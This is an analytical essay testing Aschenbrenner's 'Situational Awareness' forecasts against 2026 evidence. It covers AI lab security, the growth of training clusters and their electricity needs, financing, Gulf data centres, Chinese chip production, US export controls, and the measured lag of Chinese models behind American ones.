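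Individual labs' security is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner noted that Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4 in 2024. The defences Anthropic described in 2026 are against customers who distil its models, and do not show how well it could withstand a spy on its staff. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even after a crash programme by the companies, if it made this its top priority. RAND likewise expects that some measures at its top two security levels may need government help. The government's role so far seems more modest. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

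### Whether dozens of people are enough

Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets are defensible because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. Limiting the secret to fewer people would help. If each person who knows it independently has a 0.1% chance of passing it on in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63% with 1,000 people and 5% with 50.

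Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less optimistic about keeping the group that small. A small team can keep some secrets, but many techniques are useful only if engineers across the company can apply them. A lab has many secrets, each known to its own group of people. An AI coding assistant with access to the company's whole codebase might also reveal a secret to an employee who should not see it.

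Aschenbrenner accepts that more people need to know the basic idea than the details. But the example of R1 suggests that the basic idea may be all a capable rival needs. If so, restricting the details to a few dozen people would protect the part that such a rival can most easily work out for itself.

### The cost of secrecy

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would have a greater advantage doing research at 90% speed and keeping its secrets than at full speed with everything stolen. He is replying to the objection that strict security would slow American research too much. The 10% slowdown is his illustration, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how large the slowdown would be.

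In his comparison, American labs gain 0.5 OOM a year from algorithms at full speed and 0.45 at 90% speed. If both countries start level and China steals everything, the American advantage after two years is zero, even at full speed. If American labs instead work at 90% speed and keep their secrets, and Chinese labs discover nothing, the advantage is 0.9 OOM, or a factor of 8.

But Chinese labs make their own discoveries. If they progress at half the full American speed, they gain 0.5 OOM in two years, and the American advantage shrinks to 0.4 OOM, or a factor of 2.5. At 90% of the full American speed, the advantage disappears. At 100%, they move ahead, and the United States would have done better without the security.

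Security increases the lead only if it slows the follower by more than it slows the leader. Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes the most favourable case, in which security stops a follower that would otherwise run at full speed. Suppose instead that Chinese labs would run at 80% of full American speed with leaks and at 60% without them. Preventing leaks would then slow them by 20% of full American speed, so it would increase the lead if it slowed American labs by 10% but reduce it if it slowed them by 25%.

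Chinese labs would probably still make considerable progress. R1 is one sign of this, and a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited by EconoTimes found that 41% of the authors in its sample from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in China, compared with 34% in the United States. This makes the top two security levels hard to justify for every secret. Reserving them for methods that rivals are unlikely to find for years makes more sense, but a lab may not know in advance which methods those are.

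Aschenbrenner gives two more reasons to act early. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, even if the country would gain from all of them slowing down, so he does not expect the labs to do so unprompted. He also expects the government to insist on strict security eventually, and thinks a sudden crackdown would do more damage than gradual preparation. RAND's findings support at least part of this, since secure buildings and staff clearances can take years to arrange.

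The case for strict security is stronger for model weights than for ideas. A rival may rediscover a method on its own, but without stolen weights it has to train a comparable model itself. Weights can also stay on a few well-guarded servers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict security for weights to interfere less with daily work than strict security for ideas.

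## Trillion-dollar clusters, American electricity and data-centre location

Protecting a model's weights also requires protecting the data centres where the model runs, and Aschenbrenner expects these to become enormous. *Situational Awareness* projects the size of the largest training cluster, the set of connected chips on which a lab trains one model, up to about 2030. He counts chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia processor that leading labs were buying in 2024.

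| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

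Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster would then train and run superintelligence, or provide a second chance at AGI if it turned out to be harder than expected. His argument about leads can therefore hold even if nobody builds the trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

### From chips to watts

The table starts from outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which Aschenbrenner counts as 10,000 H100s. Each later row lists a cluster ten times larger than the one before, in line with his trend of half an order of magnitude a year.

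An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling, networking and storage roughly double that. Aschenbrenner uses 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent, allowing for some gains in chip efficiency. At that rate, the 2030 cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need 100 GW. Running all year, it would use 876 TWh, or 21% of the 4,250 TWh that the United States produces annually.

The cost is less certain. At $25,000 a chip, and as much again for the rest of the data centre, the GPT-4 cluster cost $500 million. A cluster 10,000 times bigger would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. Aschenbrenner assumes that computing power per dollar improves by about 35% a year, which over eight years would cut the cost by a factor of 11, to about $450 billion. His figure of over $1 trillion is rather high for his own assumptions, although he also expects data centres to become more expensive as companies have to build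 new power plants for them.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. The table lists the five largest sites in late November 2026. IT power is the capacity needed for the computers alone, without cooling.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 840 |
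| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |

Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, so four of the five sites need roughly 1,000 to 1,300 watts per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb was slightly low.

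His projection for 2026 was also close. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 times the chips he expected. In September Epoch AI put the capital cost of SpaceXAI's Colossus campus in Memphis at $48.7 billion (Heffernan, *Musk and Colossus*, 2026). The power figures are approximate, with an 80% chance that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

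SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic all use the Colossus 2 data centre, and a company can divide a site between training, experiments and serving customers. The largest training run of 2026 may therefore have used far fewer chips than the largest site contains.

Since 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or almost exactly 0.5 OOM a year. The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt. If both trends continued for four years from Colossus 2, the largest site in late 2030 would have about 170 million H100-equivalents. It would need about 35 GW for its computers, or 40 to 50 GW with cooling. The cluster Aschenbrenner predicted would then exist, but it would use about half the electricity he expected.

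Four years is a long way to extend a two-year-old trend. An older Epoch AI study found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year, which would give 9 GW in 2030. Current building plans also fall short of the faster trend. The largest site Epoch AI expects in 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.3 GW of IT power, compared with the projected 10 GW. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, and the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so bigger ones could still open before the end of 2028.

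### What companies spend in total

Aschenbrenner separately projects all AI investment worldwide, because labs also need chips to serve customers and several companies will have large clusters. He projects about $500 billion in 2026, more than $1 trillion in 2027 and $8 trillion in 2030, when AI would use as much electricity as the United States now produces.

The 2026 figure looks too low, if anything. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from company guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a total of $720–740 billion that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Some of this money is not spent on AI, but the four companies' spending in the third quarter alone was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

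The even larger figure of more than $3 trillion refers to future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres. The total is a poor guide to how much the companies will spend in any one year, and an even poorer one to the cost of a single cluster.

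Aschenbrenner noted that $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, while the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4%. He found larger precedents in the private sector, such as British railway investment in the 1840s, which totalled about 40% of a year's GDP. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells had reached 2.5% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3%, so the boom accounts for roughly 1.2 percentage points of the total.

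### Why power became a constraint

In 2024 Aschenbrenner reported that "Where do I find 10GW?" was a favourite topic of conversation in San Francisco. American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and most of the output of existing power plants was already committed under long-term contracts. Utilities had raised their five-year growth forecast from 2.6% to only 4.7%.

A company that wants a gigawatt from the grid first has to wait while the utility or grid operator studies whether the network can carry the load. The network may then need new lines and large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. New power plants need permits and turbines. Any of these steps can take longer than building the data centre.

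Gas turbines became especially scarce. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that waiting times for the largest ones reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in a large area of the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available in a future year. Its 2028/29 auction fell 6,831 MW short of the amount it needs for reliability, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026).

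Even owners of operating sites can't be sure when more power will arrive. On 29 November Elon Musk wrote that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, was connecting Colossus 2 to almost 1 GW more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility had not confirmed the amount or a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

Aschenbrenner considered chips a smaller problem than electricity. He estimated that AI chips took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so capacity could be diverted from phones and other products. But he expected shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory. Klein still describes the supply of AI processors and memory as tight in late 2026.

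### Natural gas and deregulation

Aschenbrenner proposed solving the power problem with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, which he thought could generate 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with more efficient combined-cycle plants. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months.

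His figures imply a few more wells. If 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day can generate 250 GW, then 100 GW takes 14.4 billion, or 1,440 wells at the 10 million cubic feet a day he assumes for each. Simple generators would require 2,400 wells, but drilling even that many would take less than two years, so gas supply is unlikely to stop the project.

Turbine supply is a more serious problem. Aschenbrenner thought that building 100 GW of gas plants would be hard but feasible and would cost about $100 billion, and that a combined-cycle plant takes about two years. With a six-year wait for the largest turbines, a company ordering one in late 2026 would receive it in 2032.

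Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to building in America "entirely self-made". He blames technology companies' climate commitments, environmental reviews, utility regulation and federal rules on transmission lines. He wants the government to grant exemptions from environmental review, override utility regulation and free up land. If companies won't burn gas, he thinks broad deregulation could at least make very large solar, battery, geothermal and small nuclear projects possible. This part of his diagnosis is too simple, because faster permits would shorten many of the delays but would not increase the supply of turbines.

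Companies have largely followed Aschenbrenner's advice to generate their own power. Uptime Intelligence (2026), which tracks proposals for data centres above 100 MW, found that the largest ones in the first half of the year still planned to operate entirely off the grid. Others combine a grid connection with on-site generation. SpaceX's proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, would use up to 6 GW, and the company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades. Gas turbines may supply the campus in the meantime, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

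On-site power lets a company start running a data centre before the grid is ready, which helps explain why the record for power at a single site has kept doubling despite the shortages. But generating power on site does not increase the world's supply of turbines, and the next few doublings will need far more of them.

### Financing and local opposition

Aschenbrenner thought companies would keep investing as long as each round of spending brought in enough revenue to justify the next. To show how quickly revenue could grow, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year.

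By late 2026 Alphabet and Meta were spending so much that their free cash flow was negative, Stanciuc reports, and Oracle did not expect to return to positive cash flow until 2028. The research firm Gartner warned that much of the investment might never pay off. In October, fears about the spending contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies.

So far this strain has not stopped construction. In August Epoch AI studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. When Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, it blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies. Both support Aschenbrenner's view that companies have more trouble finding places to spend the money than raising it. But a company that has to borrow depends on investors' confidence, and a long fall in share prices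 could slow the build-out even if the power were available.

He paid less attention to the people who live near the sites. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. The Pew Research Center found that the share who consider data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. AIAIAI.FYI, which collects both polls, also lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects and 96 large sites that are operating or under construction.

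Some of these disputes concern very large projects. Arizona's attorney general asked Cochise County to delay its 9 December vote on the SpaceX campus. New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on very large data centres in July. The state has not decided whether the order covers a 500 MW project that the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are fighting in court, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*. Aschenbrenner's proposal to free up land with federal powers might speed up some projects, but using them to override local objections would probably be unpopular.

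### Building in the Gulf

Difficulties building in the United States make foreign sites more attractive. Aschenbrenner wrote that Middle Eastern governments were offering abundant power in return for a say in AGI. He objects mainly because of security. Anyone with physical access to a data centre can more easily steal a model's weights, for example by measuring signals that the hardware gives off, and could pass them to China. The host government could also seize the site and run AGI itself, or threaten to do so to get its way.

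Aschenbrenner is less worried about chip factories abroad, which he compares to foreign uranium deposits, than about data centres abroad, which he compares to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He would therefore put the clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, and leave much of chip production to countries such as Japan and South Korea.

In 2024 *Situational Awareness* cited rumours of a Kuwaiti cluster with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, planned for about 2026. Companies have built one site of that size, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the five largest sites are all in the United States. But in May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building. It includes Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain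 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The Emirati government had also promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, and the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres on the campus. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended the Gulf deals by arguing that if the United States refused to sell, these countries would buy from Chinese suppliers.

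Such safeguards work better against smuggling than seizure, because an American operator can notice missing chips but cannot stop the host government from taking over the building. A lab could limit the damage from a seizure by keeping its most valuable weights in the United States, but the foreign site then could not run the lab's best models.

The exposure is small for now. Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power. It projects that the site will have 2 million by the start of 2028, more than any site has today and over half of what it expects Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to have by then. That is also when Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research.

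## Whether China can match American chips and electricity

Keeping AI clusters out of dictatorships only helps the United States if China can't build equally large ones at home. Aschenbrenner thought it could. In Situational Awareness, he described a clear path for China to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms.

His case about chips starts from the 7-nanometre (7 nm) manufacturing process, which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had mastered by 2024. Nvidia had moved on to denser chips, but GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which are also 7 nm chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B, made by SMIC, performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000. Nvidia's H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000–25,000. For the same performance, Huawei's chips therefore cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's.

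Aschenbrenner thought China could afford higher chip manufacturing costs. He estimated that manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and that chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, manufacturing is less than 12% of the cost of a data centre, and tripling it would raise the total by less than a quarter.

He called the number of these chips China could make a critical open question, but he expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 GW, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He therefore found it quite plausible that China would outbuild the United States.

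The price estimate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. The number of chips is more of a problem.

### What limits Chinese chip production

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a chip onto silicon. The densest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to produce finer features, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference before 2030.

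The second limit is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects are scattered over the silicon, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If there were one defect per five square centimetres on average, about 26% of chips measuring 665 square millimetres would be free of defects, compared with 45% of chips measuring 400. Those are roughly the sizes of the pieces of silicon in Huawei's 910C and 950, respectively, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yield.

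The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expressed some surprise that HBM was not under export control. The United States restricted it in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates Huawei's production for that year as follows.

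| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

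Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% using the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. This comparison leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic scenario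 for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia makes now.

### How much computing power each country has

The gap in computing power between the two countries is smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, because China also has many Nvidia chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage at nine to one, and the China analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates it at roughly seven to one. By these estimates, China has 10–12.5% of the two countries' combined computing power and a somewhat smaller share of the world's.

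Chinese companies have also rented a lot of computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the amount at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies were therefore renting more computing power abroad than Huawei was going to produce that year. The 2027 forecast predates the American restrictions of November 2026.

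The gap looks larger at individual sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat these could remove. Since the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power they can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them were operating. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips each building contained.

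They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12%. With Epoch AI's higher late-November figure for Colossus 2, the central estimate falls to 5.5%.

Horinger is probably typical of the largest Chinese sites. Only two of the others that Cottier and Bye reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

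A seven- to ninefold gap is 0.85 to 0.95 OOMs. At Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 OOM a year for training compute, China would need almost two years to close it even if American compute stopped growing. China would therefore remain well behind in computing power even if it stole every American algorithm, which is a serious problem for his claim that theft would allow it to match American models.

But the national total matters less if a government can concentrate its chips. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill a site about 60% as large as Colossus 2. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. A single Chinese project could then train a model at a scale similar to one American company's. It would have much less computing power left for experiments and for running the finished model, and other Chinese companies would have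 to do without new Huawei chips.

Chinese chips are also hard to use well. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

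Running a finished model is easier than training one. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Some training may be moving to Chinese chips too. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

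### When electricity is the constraint

China has kept building power plants much faster than the United States. Its generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW of additions, including batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it.

A country can run only as many AI chips as it has and can power. The table compares the power needed to run a year's chips with the power capacity each country added the year before. It uses the power per H100-equivalent at Horinger and at Colossus 2, plus 30% for cooling and other overheads.

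| | China, Huawei chips | United States, Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents made in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| IT power per H100-equivalent | 2,100 W | 840 W |
| Total power needed | 2.4 GW | 25 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | About 540 GW | About 53 GW |
| Power needed as a share of capacity added | 0.4% | 47% |

The comparison is rough because Nvidia sells many of its chips outside the United States, and most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum. Still, the two countries clearly face different constraints. American companies can buy chips faster than they can find power for them, while Huawei cannot make enough chips to use more than a small fraction of China's new electricity.

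If China's new power plants produce a fifth of their capacity on average, and a tenth of that output goes to AI, AI would get 10.8 GW, enough for about 4 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency. Electricity would become the constraint only if Huawei made more than four times as many H100-equivalents a year as it does now. Huawei would do so in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, although more efficient chips could delay this.

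To build Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster with chips like those at Horinger, China would need 37 million H100-equivalents, or about 42 years of Huawei's present output. He was right that China could supply the power more easily, but it would have very few chips to run on it.

Cheap and plentiful electricity helps Huawei make up for weaker chips. Horinger uses 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, which would be a much bigger handicap in the United States. Huawei also links far more chips into one fast network than Nvidia does, and its next system will connect up to 8,192. Epoch AI thinks this networking could narrow the gap in practice but not close it, because traffic between distant chips may have to pass through congested links.

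Demand in China for Huawei's AI chips already exceeds what the company can produce. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had therefore put off selling them abroad.

### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. A year later the government restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory. By April 2025 China had legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

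That month the Trump administration stopped the sales by requiring a licence for the H20. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25% of the revenue.

By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases. Its regulators had questioned whether the H20 was secure, and it later held up imports of the H200. China has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, which draws on reporting by The Information and The New York Times. This is hard to reconcile with an all-out race to superintelligence, since a government in such a race would want every good chip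 it could get.

Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall with smuggled and rented chips. Smugglers had been supplying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, still the usual choice for training leading models. After the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, more Chinese companies rented Blackwell chips in foreign data centres, which was legal. Parekh reports that Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and that they were vital for training its Kimi K3 model.

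The US Commerce Department moved to close this route in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

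Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia announced it was halting all sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November in a scandal. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) connects the scandal with his efforts to keep selling to China. Huang returned to the job later that month, and the rule stayed in place.

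### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that they do is how much Huawei has depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. As Huawei's stockpiles run out, it has had to design a chip without high-bandwidth memory, and more than half of the Ascend 950s it makes in 2026 lack it.

Supporters also point to the American chips China could have bought. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so 3 million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. The Council also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce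 less than half of Nvidia's output. That seems exaggerated, because by Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's output for 2026.

Critics reply that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market as Nvidia retreated. Tom's Hardware, in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to supply nearly all of it. A large market share gives Chinese chipmakers money for research and new factories, although the market is still short of chips.

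Losing access to Nvidia chips may also improve the software for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese labs that cannot get Nvidia chips could run more of their work on Ascend, find problems and help Huawei fix them. Better software would then attract more users. Nvidia built much of its own advantage this way, so selling China more Nvidia chips would probably slow the process.

In the next few years, though, extra customers wouldn't help Huawei much, because it already has more than it can supply. It lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced lithography machines, both of which the controls restrict. Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022 and has turned away Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, so relaxing the controls might not have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

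The case for the controls therefore depends partly on when AI takes over AI research. If this happens in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner expects, China will probably have far less computing power than the United States. If it happens well into the 2030s, China may have its own EUV machines and plenty of HBM, and its advantage in electricity could become as important as he predicted. For these reasons, a contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030.

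## The measured gap between American and Chinese models since 2023

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but their models are not ahead by nearly as much. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models anywhere from a couple of weeks to nine months behind. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

### Three ways to measure a gap

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare scores on the same test. Another is to ask how many months ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. A third is to compare computing power, either the amount each model took to train or the effective compute that the difference in ability represents.

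These measures can move in different directions. Suppose the odds of a country's best model solving a typical test problem rise tenfold every eight months, and that China is always eight months behind.

| Month | American score | Chinese score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
| 8 | 91% | 50% | 41 points |
| 16 | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| 24 | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

The difference in scores almost disappears because the test becomes too easy for both models. China is still eight months behind, and a harder test would show it.

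The difference in scores can also grow while the lag stays the same. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag amounts to 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

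The gap can also look different when measured by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 calculations, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August, with 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 therefore used about 16 times as many, a difference of 1.2 OOMs, or 2.4 years of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOM a year. But Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points lower on the index, which is about four months of progress. Moonshot may have had more efficient methods, or may have trained the model on the outputs of American models. The figure for GPT-5 could also be wrong, since Epoch AI marks it as speculative.

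### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek V4

Between 2023 and late 2025, every model that took the top score on the Capabilities Index was American. The best Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day and counted back to the last time the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

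The 14-month lag began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Chinese labs later narrowed the lag to a minimum of four months, but it grew again. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

For early 2026, open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. They also scored 8 points lower on average, which would be about seven months of progress at the usual rate. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. On the day of a big American release, open models may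 fall many points behind even though they were level the day before.

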